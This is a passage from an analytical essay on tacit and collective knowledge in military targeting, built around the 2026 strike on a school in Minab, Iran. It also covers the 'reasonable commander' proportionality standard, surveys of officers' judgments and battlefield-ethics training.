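| Checking a no-strike list | Yes | No, once staff have fixed the list | No, though entries go out of date | Explicit |
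| Estimating civilian harm | The arithmetic, yes; the inputs, only partly | The arithmetic, no; the inputs, yes | The arithmetic, no; care over the inputs, yes | Explicit method, mixed inputs |
| Recognising objects in imagery | Only partly | Seldom | Slowly, if at all | Somatic |
| Holding fire under stress | No | Stopping, no; knowing when to stop, yes | Probably more from lack of practice | Somatic |
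| Reading behaviour as hostile intent | Only partly | Yes | Partly | Collective, but much of it belongs to local people |
| Deciding that a check is good enough | A minimum, yes; the rest, no | Yes | Yes | Collective |
| Waiting when attack is permitted | No | Yes | Probably | Collective and personal |
| Speaking up against a strike | The procedure, yes; its use, no | Yes | Yes | Collective |

### Lists, eyes and trigger fingers

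A computer, or an officer who has never met the crew, can compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list. Keeping the list accurate takes more work, since somebody has to find out whether a clinic has closed or a warehouse has become a mosque. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's written procedures cover much of this work, but they cannot specify how hard staff should look for mistakes when nobody has reported one. Staff have to judge that, just as they have to judge when a check is good enough.

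Recognising a rocket launcher takes training, as reading a chest X-ray does, but what counts as a launcher doesn't change from place to place, and later photographs can correct an analyst's mistakes if her colleagues don't. Software can learn the same task from labelled pictures. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old for this technology and are a poor guide to what it can do now. They measured how well the software had learned the task, and even in 2024 they were no reason to think that the task required membership of a unit.

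Collins could object that people also have to agree on what they are recognising. A pickup with a machine gun bolted to the back is a military vehicle in most places, but it may not be in a town where shopkeepers guard their own convoys. The objection seems right about whether the pickup counts as "military", but an analyst can identify the machine gun without knowing anything about the town. Interpreting the gun's presence is a matter of judging hostile intent.

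Holding fire under stress may likewise depend on both the individual and the group. The shoot/don't-shoot experiments suggest that stopping a shot is an individual ability, but their players fired alone. A soldier in a patrol may also fire or hold fire because the next soldier does, so an experiment that tested whole patrols might show that the group matters more than these experiments suggest.

### Where the sorting is disputed

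Whether four men loading a truck are showing hostile intent depends on social context, most of all that of the valley. A farmer's son who has never seen a drone might judge the scene better than the drone crew, because he knows when people move irrigation pipe. On Collins's account, this knowledge belongs to the farmers, and the crew has only learned some of it by watching. Keeping the crew together for years would not preserve the farmers' knowledge, and an armed force might do better to ask people who live in the valley.

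The records view is also plausible for this part of the decision, since a model trained on months of video would learn the farmers' routine, though it might be wrong once they changed their crop or their hours. The crew adds a sense of how suspicious a scene has to look before anyone calls it hostile. Two crews with the same knowledge of farming could set that threshold differently.

A written rule can only partly settle whether a check is good enough. A command could require two independent sources and imagery less than 90 days old, and an outsider could apply most of that. But she would still have to decide whether two reports are independent if both informants heard the story from the same cousin, whether 90 days is recent enough in a fast-growing town, and whether the commander may waive the rule on the first night of a war. Colleagues settle such questions by sending weak target folders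 back. If they stop doing so, the standard falls to whatever gets through, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

This part may nevertheless be easier to learn from records than restraint is, because rejecting a target leaves a file. A model could be trained on which folders reviewers returned and what they asked for. It would also learn any careless habits they had, such as accepting old imagery.

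Waiting when attack is permitted fails the statement test partly by definition. If a commander orders crews to wait whenever they see a child, attack is no longer permitted in those cases, and crews who wait are following a rule. Restraint therefore covers only the cases that nobody has yet turned into a rule, so failing the test is weak evidence that restraint involves a special kind of knowledge. Dreyfus would attribute restraint to the expert, who sees that this is a moment to wait. But the consequences of waiting also depend on other people. A pilot whose commander treats every escaped truck as a failure will find fewer moments to wait than an equally skilled pilot whose commander does not.

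Whether the pilot listens when the analyst says "wait" depends on her record with him, which a replacement cannot acquire from a handbook. Courage, a personal trait, may explain only why she speaks up. Written procedures help to some extent. After the strike at Minab, Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns and for getting a target reviewed afterwards (Kaine, 2026). Without such procedures an analyst may have nobody to tell, but even with them somebody must still decide whether her doubt is worth the delay.

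### One harm estimate, with two categories

Suppose staff are considering an attack on a building with 1,200 square metres of floor space. A very simple estimate of the civilians at risk multiplies three numbers:

civilians at risk = civilians per square metre × area in square metres × share present at the time

These figures are invented, and the military's method is more elaborate. If staff record the 1,200-square-metre building as a barracks, they might assume one civilian worker, such as a cook, per 500 square metres, with half of these workers present. That gives 0.002 × 1,200 × 0.5, or 1.2 civilians. If they record it as a school, they might assume one person per five square metres, with nine-tenths present on a school morning. That gives 0.2 × 1,200 × 0.9, or 216 civilians.

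A spreadsheet can do this multiplication as well as any crew, and an officer on another continent can check it. Ordinary errors in the numbers also have a limited effect. If the density of pupils is wrong by 20 percent either way, the school's total changes to about 173 or 259, whereas entering "barracks" for "school" makes the total 180 times too small.

Estimating the share present also requires some knowledge of how local people live. Saturday is a school day in Iran, as Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) points out. An outsider who assumed that schools close on Saturdays might enter a share of 0.02 and conclude that fewer than five people were at risk. This fact is easy to state, but the officer has to realise she needs it.

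The category also affects how closely anyone reviews the result. Suppose any attack that puts more than 30 civilians at risk needs approval from Washington. An attack would need that approval if the building were labelled a school, but not if it were labelled a barracks. A school should also be on the no-strike list. Wrongly labelling a school as a barracks can therefore lead to a no-strike check that finds nothing, a low estimate of the civilians at risk, and local approval. A commander who sees all three may take them for independent assurances, although they depend on the same label.

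A passer-by could usually tell whether a building is a barracks or a school. Some cases are harder, such as when soldiers' families live in the barracks or a militia sleeps in the school gym. Experienced officers also disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, even when they agree on how much to expect. But staff can make serious mistakes even in easy cases if they rely on a category that nobody has checked for years.

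### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

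The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at 157 to 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered the Iranian authorities' figure from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Some accounts still give about 175 deaths. In July CNN repeated Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults, which add up to 182. The lower figures look more reliable because investigators matched them to names.

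The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its report. Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, received the findings in April, according to Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he delivered the report. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the partisan site Crust News, cites an October Bloomberg story that his advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November elections. Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, although satellite images and a United Nations investigation support parts of their account.

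#### The building and the database

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Airwars quotes NPR's reading of satellite imagery, according to which walls went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's September investigation found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, though its headline names only AI and the officials gave several causes. Reuters found that the school had also had an online presence for years, including dozens of photographs of its pupils.

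When the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command, its "target coding" still labelled the school as a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. This label is the "barracks" entry in the worked estimate. The missing knowledge was explicit, and an outsider could probably have supplied it after looking at the 2018 image for a minute.

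#### The analyst's note

In 2019 one analyst did notice the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. An official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school but the people developing targets did not know.

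Collins would class this failure as relational. Taber's complaint about that category applies here, though, because the analyst had written down what she knew and the target developers knew nothing about the school. Whatever the label, a link between two databases would have given the developers her note.

The undelivered note does not explain why nobody else noticed the school. Kaine's letter says that the military kept revalidating the building as a legitimate target. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed it several times, and cites the *New York Times* as saying that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already visible. Reviewers would then have passed a picture of a school as a naval building, perhaps because the database led them to expect one. If the imagery was older, they passed a picture that was too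 old to rely on. In both cases they accepted too weak a check, and deciding whether a check is strong enough is the part of the judgment that depends most on colleagues' corrections.

#### The warnings

CNN reported in July that senior officers had received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers added the targets to the strike list anyway, according to CNN's account as relayed in Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts to recheck the intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

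The commanders had explicit warnings that the data was old, and they judged it good enough for the first day of a war. Doctrine allowed this because vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If the official described the old practice accurately, the profession had been enforcing a stricter standard than the one in its manual, and an outsider who had read only the manual would not have known about it.

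#### The cuts to civilian harm staff

In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office to help the armed forces avoid harming civilians. Hegseth cut it heavily after he took charge of the Pentagon in 2025. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had cut its staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

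A team of ten could have split a thousand targets into a hundred each, but the one member who remained had them all. The cuts removed several kinds of knowledge at once. Explicit lists went unmaintained, trained people took their experience with them, and other staff lost colleagues whose job was to interrupt. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Bryant gives examples of questions he thinks nobody asked about the school, beginning with "Is this still actually a military target?" Such questions are simple enough to print on a card, but a card would not give anyone the time to answer them or the standing to delay a strike until they had.

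The old staff might not have saved the school. Bryant says the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he was at the Pentagon, and the building stayed on the target list throughout the years when the centre was fully staffed. He has also publicly criticised the cuts. The cuts removed a chance of catching the mistake, but nobody outside the investigation can say how good that chance was.

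#### The pace, and what staff expected of Maven

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg reported that Maven had helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Speed limits how much knowledge of any kind people can use, but it cannot explain the whole failure. Kaine describes the lists as preselected, so staff had years to check the building before they had to work quickly.

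Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Members of an experienced crew know what each colleague will check, and these staff seem to have assumed something similar about the software. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that had always been the arrangement, the missing knowledge was relational, because one sentence in a briefing could have corrected the assumption. But people who believe that somebody else is checking tend to check less themselves, and that habit is harder to correct with a briefing.

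Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which a system did display warnings. Perhaps senior commanders saw general warnings about old data on one platform while other staff waited for Maven to pick out particular sites. The Pentagon's report should be able to settle this.

AI probably affected the speed of the campaign more than the choice of the school. The Arms Control Association describes the target list as AI-generated but says that AI's role in the strike is unclear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. The blogger dolos suggests in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that planners listed the whole naval base before 2013 and that the building then stayed in a contingency plan. This is a guess, but it fits Kaine's description of a target that staff kept revalidating. Mistakes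 like this also predate the technology. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but nobody had corrected the target databases.

### A data fault or a lapsed standard

One reading of Minab is that people failed at a task that software does well. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school and Reuters found it in business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public maps automatically and send any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and, in its words, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". On this reading, the analyst had already stated in 2019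 that the building was a school, and the military only needed to pass that judgment on.

The other reading is that people had stopped insisting on a proper check. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that before the cuts, US forces had improved their targeting by drawing on several intelligence sources, using teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. It says that reliance on outdated information or weaker oversight would suggest that this process had broken down. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. If he is right, standards began to fall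 long before the cuts or the war.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The mission's finding concerns legal responsibility and does not show whether better software would have prevented the strike.

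CNN's report is the best evidence against a purely technical explanation, because it describes a warning that reached people who could act on it. They might not have acted on another warning either. But much depends on how specific the warning was. If half the targets in Iran carried an alert that the data was old, the alert did not distinguish the school from several hundred real military sites, and commanders in a hurry would have been tempted to ignore all such alerts. A warning that a public map showed a primary school at those coordinates would have been much harder to ignore. The Pentagon could help to decide between these explanations by publishing how many targets carried the alert, how many of those targets staff rechecked, and what happened when they found an error.

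On present evidence, the data fault gave the building the wrong label, and the lapse in checking let the label stand for so long. Software could do much of the noticing, especially for buildings that the public can look up. Someone would still have to decide what to do at two in the morning with 300 flagged targets and an order to attack at dawn. A commander could require a person to clear each flagged target before it goes forward, but this rule would not make another school any safer if colleagues accepted a glance as clearance.

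What the staff learned from Minab depends partly on what they were allowed to find out. CNN's sources said that analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence after such a strike, but that nobody had ordered a review by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers know what was said in those interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

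## Whether practitioners share a standard

Anyone who says that a standard lapsed before the strike on Minab assumes that targeting staff shared one. If they did, officers who consider the same attack should agree with one another more than with outsiders. Lawyers seem to rely on such agreement when they ask what harm to civilians a reasonable commander would have considered excessive.

### The reasonable commander in court

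After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had a committee review the campaign for possible crimes. The committee's report starts with easy cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most cases are harder because they require comparing unlike things, such as human lives and the capture of a hill. The committee listed questions the law leaves open, such as how much danger to their own troops commanders must accept to spare civilians.

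The committee suggested that the "reasonable military commander" should do the weighing. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the same attack differently, and that commanders with different doctrine, combat experience or national military histories would sometimes disagree in close cases. But it also thought reasonable commanders would often agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

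The tribunal's judges used a slightly different test when they tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. In the ICTY's 2003 judgment, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, they asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test depends on what the attacker could have foreseen, and according to the ICTY's summary of the case, the rule does not refer to the damage actually caused.

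Both tests can be read as the law deferring to collective tacit knowledge. Lawyers have no formula for "excessive", so they point to the sort of person who would recognise it, much as the early laser builders could explain "short" only by pointing to lasers that worked. On this reading, a court has to find out what competent commanders accept before it can say what the law requires.

But courts do not defer to commanders completely. "Reasonable" describes how commanders ought to judge, and a whole profession can fall short of that. The committee remarked that the fire-bombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo would be unlawful under the 1977 protocol, although the air forces of the time had accepted it. The Galić judges also decided a good deal without special military knowledge. They used craters, eyewitnesses and the distance to the nearest possible military posts to find that three mortar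 shells that killed six children in a residential neighbourhood on a quiet day in January 1994 were, at the very least, an indiscriminate attack. If courts defer to practitioners, they do so mainly in close cases, where the committee also expected practitioners to disagree.

### Kalpouzos on law and algorithms

If commanders know what is excessive but cannot state it, engineers cannot simply write the answer into a weapon. In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) goes further and argues that nobody should think of the law of war as something a machine could apply. His title refers to the distance he thinks armed forces seek through technology, from their enemies and from their own human failings. He says lawyers help armed forces seek this distance when they treat a rule such as proportionality as a finished series of steps and wait for engineers to build a machine that can carry out those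 steps. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has already written an algorithm for proportionality.

Kalpouzos draws on Dreyfus's view that know-how depends on feelings and a body, and on Collins's view that concepts belong to a changing social life. Anyone who coded proportionality would therefore fix one version of it and give it back to commanders looking more objective than it is. Kalpouzos also recalls a dispute between the computer scientists John McCarthy and Joseph Weizenbaum. McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity".

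Weizenbaum objected to what people might do with computers, however capable computers became. Kalpouzos makes this kind of objection too, but he also objects that AI is limited in what it can do. He says that learning networks only mimic thought and that AI can never get beyond mechanical tasks, which is hard to maintain now that AI helps to settle open problems in mathematics. His other objection would apply even to a machine that matched a good commander's every decision. Rules about killing combine conflicting values, and he thinks people have to take responsibility for interpreting them, particularly when those who apply the rules are risking their own lives. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, raises a related concern that staff using software that only gives advice may come to treat proportionality as a calculation and stop deliberating.

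None of this requires commanders to agree. Kalpouzos wants lawyers to embrace the uncertainty of situated judgment, which people make within particular relationships and circumstances. Two commanders might each have judgment that no algorithm could capture and still reach opposite conclusions about the same strike. That would be consistent with the personal view, but the group view requires them to have something in common.

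### What officers and academics answered

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. All respondents read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

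The officers and academics understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers, unlike the public's, varied with the factors that ought to matter. But neither the officers nor the academics came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Military experience had not produced the common answer that the phrase "reasonable commander" seems to imply.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes what was missing as a coefficient:

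acceptable civilian deaths = coefficient × military value of the attack

He had hoped experts would help find this number, but they could not. Suppose one officer's coefficient is 2 and another's is 10. For a target worth three units of military value (a hypothetical measure, since no real unit exists), the first would accept 6 deaths and the second 30. If the target became twice as valuable, they would accept 12 and 60. Both respond sensibly to the change, but the second officer still accepts five times as many deaths as the first.

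This is a problem for the group view. If officers formed one community in Collins's sense, they should have agreed on the weighting, which nobody has written down and which they could only have learned from other people. But they shared only the structure of the rule, which they could have learned from a treaty or a manual.

Perhaps they do not form one community. The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among academics as well as officers, and says that Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian casualties than American officers. The committee on the NATO bombing had predicted that national military history would matter. Some of the disagreement among the 234 officers may therefore come from putting two armies in one sample. (Their answers to a questionnaire before 2020 are not evidence of how either army has fought since.)

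Asking officers for a number may also overstate how much they would disagree in practice. Three officers might accept up to 5, 12 and 30 civilian deaths in an attack on the same target, but all three would accept an attack expected to kill two civilians and reject one expected to kill 200. They would disagree only if the expected number of deaths was between 6 and 30. The experiment is therefore consistent with the committee's prediction of agreement in clear cases. In close cases, however, civilians' safety would depend on which officer was on duty.

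Researchers have drawn different lessons from the result. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that there is serious doubt about whether experts can give practical guidance, and suggests approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than formulas. One might then ask whether a commander took civilian lives as seriously as a decent person would. This resembles Dreyfus's account of ethical expertise, in which learners follow accepted experts, but here the accepted experts disagree widely. A programme such as In the Moment would likewise have to choose which decision-makers to trust.

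Because nobody agrees on the number, Amichai Cohen, a law scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, thinks the rule should be applied mainly through the process an armed force follows before it decides to attack and how it investigates harm afterwards. This seems sensible, and officers may well agree more about a proper process than about a number, though the experiment does not establish that they do.

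### Values that people bring with them

Some of the disagreement probably begins before people join an armed force. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies conducted in Israel and the United States. In most of them, according to Petrova's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026), participants read about a country that had been attacked and was preparing to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

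Participants on the political right gave higher numbers than those on the left. The gap held whether the enemy was a real adversary, a strategic partner or an invented country, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. It was more closely related to how much participants cared about fairness and protecting individuals from harm than to loyalty to their own group.

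In the last study, participants saw data suggesting that their own political side either strongly opposed civilian casualties or largely accepted them. The data changed their beliefs about what their side thought, but not their views on how many deaths were acceptable. If officers are similar, much of the variation among them may be private opinion, and learning what their colleagues think would not reduce that variation.

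I doubt that the result carries over so easily. These participants were reacting to a statistic about strangers, who could not question their answers or send back their work. A new analyst hears what her colleagues think while they watch the same truck, and the next day they will remember what she said. Researchers would have to study people who work together to find out whether that makes a difference.

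### How to tell a shared standard from private opinion

Wide disagreement in a survey could mean that officers hold private opinions, or that they belong to units with strong but different standards. To tell which, researchers need to know who agrees with whom. For example, they could privately ask each member of three four-person drone crews for the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on a particular headquarters, then compare the answers within and between crews.

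Variance measures how spread out the answers are. It is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. The variance between crews is the same calculation for the crews' averages (if the crews are of equal size), and the share of the disagreement that goes with the unit is:

unit's share = variance between units ÷ total variance

Here are two invented sets of answers.

| | Crews agree internally | Crews do not agree internally |
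|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 2, 4, 4, 6 (average 4) | 2, 6, 12, 16 (average 9) |
| Crew B | 8, 10, 10, 12 (average 10) | 4, 8, 10, 18 (average 10) |
| Crew C | 14, 16, 16, 18 (average 16) | 4, 10, 14, 16 (average 11) |
| Variance between crews | 24 | 0.67 |
| Total variance | 26 | 26 |
| Unit's share | 92% | 3% |

Both columns contain the same twelve numbers, which average 10 and have a total variance of 26. When the crews agree internally, their averages are 4, 10 and 16. The squared distances from 10 are 36, 0 and 36, which average 24, so the unit's share of the variance is 24 ÷ 26, or 92 percent. When the crews disagree internally, their averages are 9, 10 and 11, the squared distances average 0.67, and the share falls to 3 percent. A survey that left out crew membership would show the same disagreement in both cases.

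A real study would need far more than three crews. If someone shuffled these twelve answers into crews at random, the unit's share would still average about 18 percent, so a real study would also need to find a share well above what shuffling its own answers produces.

A low share is also ambiguous. If everyone in an army answered between 9 and 11, the unit's share of the variance might be close to zero because the whole army had one standard, so researchers also have to look at the total variance. Modirzadeh (2025) gives some reason to look for a standard at that level. She draws on doctrine, planning documents and conversations with current and former military legal advisers to describe a distinctively American way of interpreting the law of war. She finds that lawyers are now adapting it to large-scale war against an adversary such as China, because they think current legal expectations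 do not fit that kind of fighting. If she is right, a model trained on the records of the counterterrorism years may have learned a national standard that is already changing. But even if lawyers share an interpretation, the commanders they advise may disagree about particular strikes.

The same calculation shows that national averages can differ even when nationality explains little of the disagreement among officers. Suppose American officers accepted 12 civilian deaths on average and Israeli officers 8, and that answers within each army had a variance of 64, which means they typically lay about 8 from that army's average. With equal numbers from each army, the variance between armies would be 4 and the total variance 68, so nationality would account for only about 6 percent of the total.

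A high share also does not prove that a crew has a tacit standard. Its members may all have read the same order, or a commander may have picked people who already thought alike. To help rule out these explanations, researchers could question newcomers when they join a crew and again a year later, using cases that no written rule covers. If the newcomers' answers moved towards their own crew's average, and this happened across different crews, the crews would probably be teaching them something. Turner could still say that the members had learned to give similar answers for different reasons, but then their answers should differ when they face a new kind of case.

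None of the experiments described above measured how much of the variation in judgments is due to the unit. De Wijze and colleagues compared professions and nationalities, and Elad-Strenger and colleagues compared political camps. Surveys of soldiers' attitudes could measure this if they recorded each soldier's unit. Until then, disagreement among surveyed officers counts against a standard that all officers share, but leaves open whether particular crews have their own.

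### What a questionnaire leaves out

Defenders of the group view can reply that officers in a real headquarters decide proportionality through discussion, in which some of them change their minds, rather than by reading a short scenario and writing down a number. They also have a damage estimate, a lawyer, the commander's guidance and a memory of what the last coordination board approved. Collins's laser builders might likewise have given very different answers if asked by telephone how short a lead should be, even though the leads in their working lasers were much alike.

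This is only a partial explanation. Officers and the public still responded differently to the bare scenarios, so removing the setting did not remove all of the officers' expertise. The laser builders also had a check that officers lack, because a laser with long leads did not work. And realism does not always produce agreement. Elad-Strenger and colleagues ran one of their studies as the war between Israel and Hamas broke out in late 2023 and still found the political divide, although these participants had no staff or lawyer to consult.

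The reply would also make the reasonable commander standard harder for courts to use. Judges assess a strike months or years later, from documents, without access to the conversations around it. If commanders can apply their standard only inside a working headquarters, a commander who testifies about what was reasonable is judging outside that setting, much as the officers who filled in the questionnaire were.

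Researchers could test the reply by restoring the setting, giving several targeting cells the same complete folder, a lawyer and a damage estimate, and having each member answer privately before and after the discussion. If the cells' final answers were close, their members would seem to share a profession-wide standard that the questionnaire failed to bring out. If each cell agreed internally but the cells remained far apart, the standard would belong to the cell, and a family's safety would depend on which cell had the file. Members of a cell might also agree because they had adopted the colonel's number, so researchers should later give them a new case without the colonel present.

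A shared standard may be especially hard to find for proportionality, because it makes people weigh lives against military gains. A similar test could use the quality of evidence instead. Each cell might receive ten target folders, some with old imagery or two reports from the same informant, and the researchers would record which folders it sent back. Staff may agree much more about which evidence is weak than about how many deaths are acceptable. Such a test would also be closer to what went wrong at Minab.

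## What enforcement within a unit adds, and what happens when the unit's standards are bad

When colleagues send back a target folder because its imagery is old, they may be enforcing a standard that the person who prepared the folder understood and hoped to get around. They may instead be deciding what the standard means, because until then nobody in the cell knew how old was too old.

According to the motivation claim, correction by colleagues and commanders only gives soldiers a reason to follow standards that somebody could state outside the unit. An armed force could then write the standards down and would need only another way to enforce them, such as inspectors or recordings. According to the interpretation claim, correction settles what a standard requires in each new case, so a written copy would always be incomplete. Only the interpretation claim gives much support to the group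 view.

Suppose a crew may not fire while a child is in danger, and a boy of about 13 leaves the targeted truck and sits on a wall some way off. The pilot thinks the boy is far enough away to be safe. The analyst says he will come back, the others side with her, and the next time it happens nobody needs to ask. According to the interpretation claim, the crew has decided something the rule left open, whereas according to the motivation claim, the rule already protected the boy and the others only stopped the pilot from ignoring it.

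Researchers could compare the claims by asking soldiers privately about new cases when they have nothing to gain from their answers. If soldiers from a lax unit gave the same answers as soldiers from a strict one but behaved worse on duty, that would mean enforcement had mainly supplied motivation. If they sincerely gave different answers, and the difference grew the longer they went without correction, enforcement would have supplied some of the content. Researchers could also give an outsider the written rules and see whether she could predict the strict unit's answers.

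### What soldiers in Iraq would report

Nobody has run that comparison, but the US Army has asked soldiers about enforcement. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) describes a study in which a team of Army experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. At the request of commanders there, the team included questions about ethics for the first time. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results do not describe the whole force.

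One question was whether they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, reported that 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would. A later paper by Army doctors gives a lower figure for the same soldiers, 581 out of 1,320, or 44 percent, and does not explain the difference. On either figure, many soldiers did not commit to reporting such an act, though not all of them would have kept quiet. The doctors counted only those who agreed or strongly agreed, so the rest include soldiers who chose the middle of the five-point scale as well as those who would have refused.

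This reluctance fits the motivation claim. The question described the victim as innocent, so soldiers had little to interpret, yet many were unwilling to act against a comrade. Other answers suggest they also disagreed about the standard. Only 47 percent of soldiers agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent would have treated all of them as insurgents. About a tenth of those surveyed admitted abusing non-combatants or damaging their property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

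The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) repeated the questions with 2,195 soldiers in 2007. After adjusting for rank, sex and time in Iraq, it found that the share who said members of their unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission had fallen from 10.0 to 7.4 percent. The share who said that members "ignore" the rules fell from 5.7 to 4.3 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A unit that ignores a rule has a problem of motivation, but one that modifies a rule may be either breaking it or working out what it requires in a situation its writers did not foresee. The team did not ask soldiers which kind of modification they meant, and it cautioned that nobody had validated the ethics questions.

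The 2007 survey recorded each soldier's company, and company membership accounted for 45.2 percent of the variation in combat experiences and 14.6 percent of the variation in ratings of unit morale. Calculating the same share for the ethics questions could show whether companies had their own standards for treating civilians. The calculation would have to allow for combat, because companies that had seen more fighting might treat civilians worse even if their standards were the same.

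### Ethics training led by the unit's own officers

After the 2007 survey showed little change, the general in command of the division south of Baghdad ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues describe the training in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011). The division's psychiatrist led a team that included a lawyer, a doctor and a chaplain. They wrote a 60-to-90-minute session around film clips, such as the village search in *Platoon* and a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers have to decide whether a child is a combatant. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who then taught their own subordinates. Everyone used the same script, but leaders could relate it to what their unit was facing.

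Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The 397 soldiers in the earlier sample answered the 2007 survey three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The 421 in the later sample answered an anonymous survey about three months after the training.

| Soldiers who reported that they... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
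| damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| faced ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

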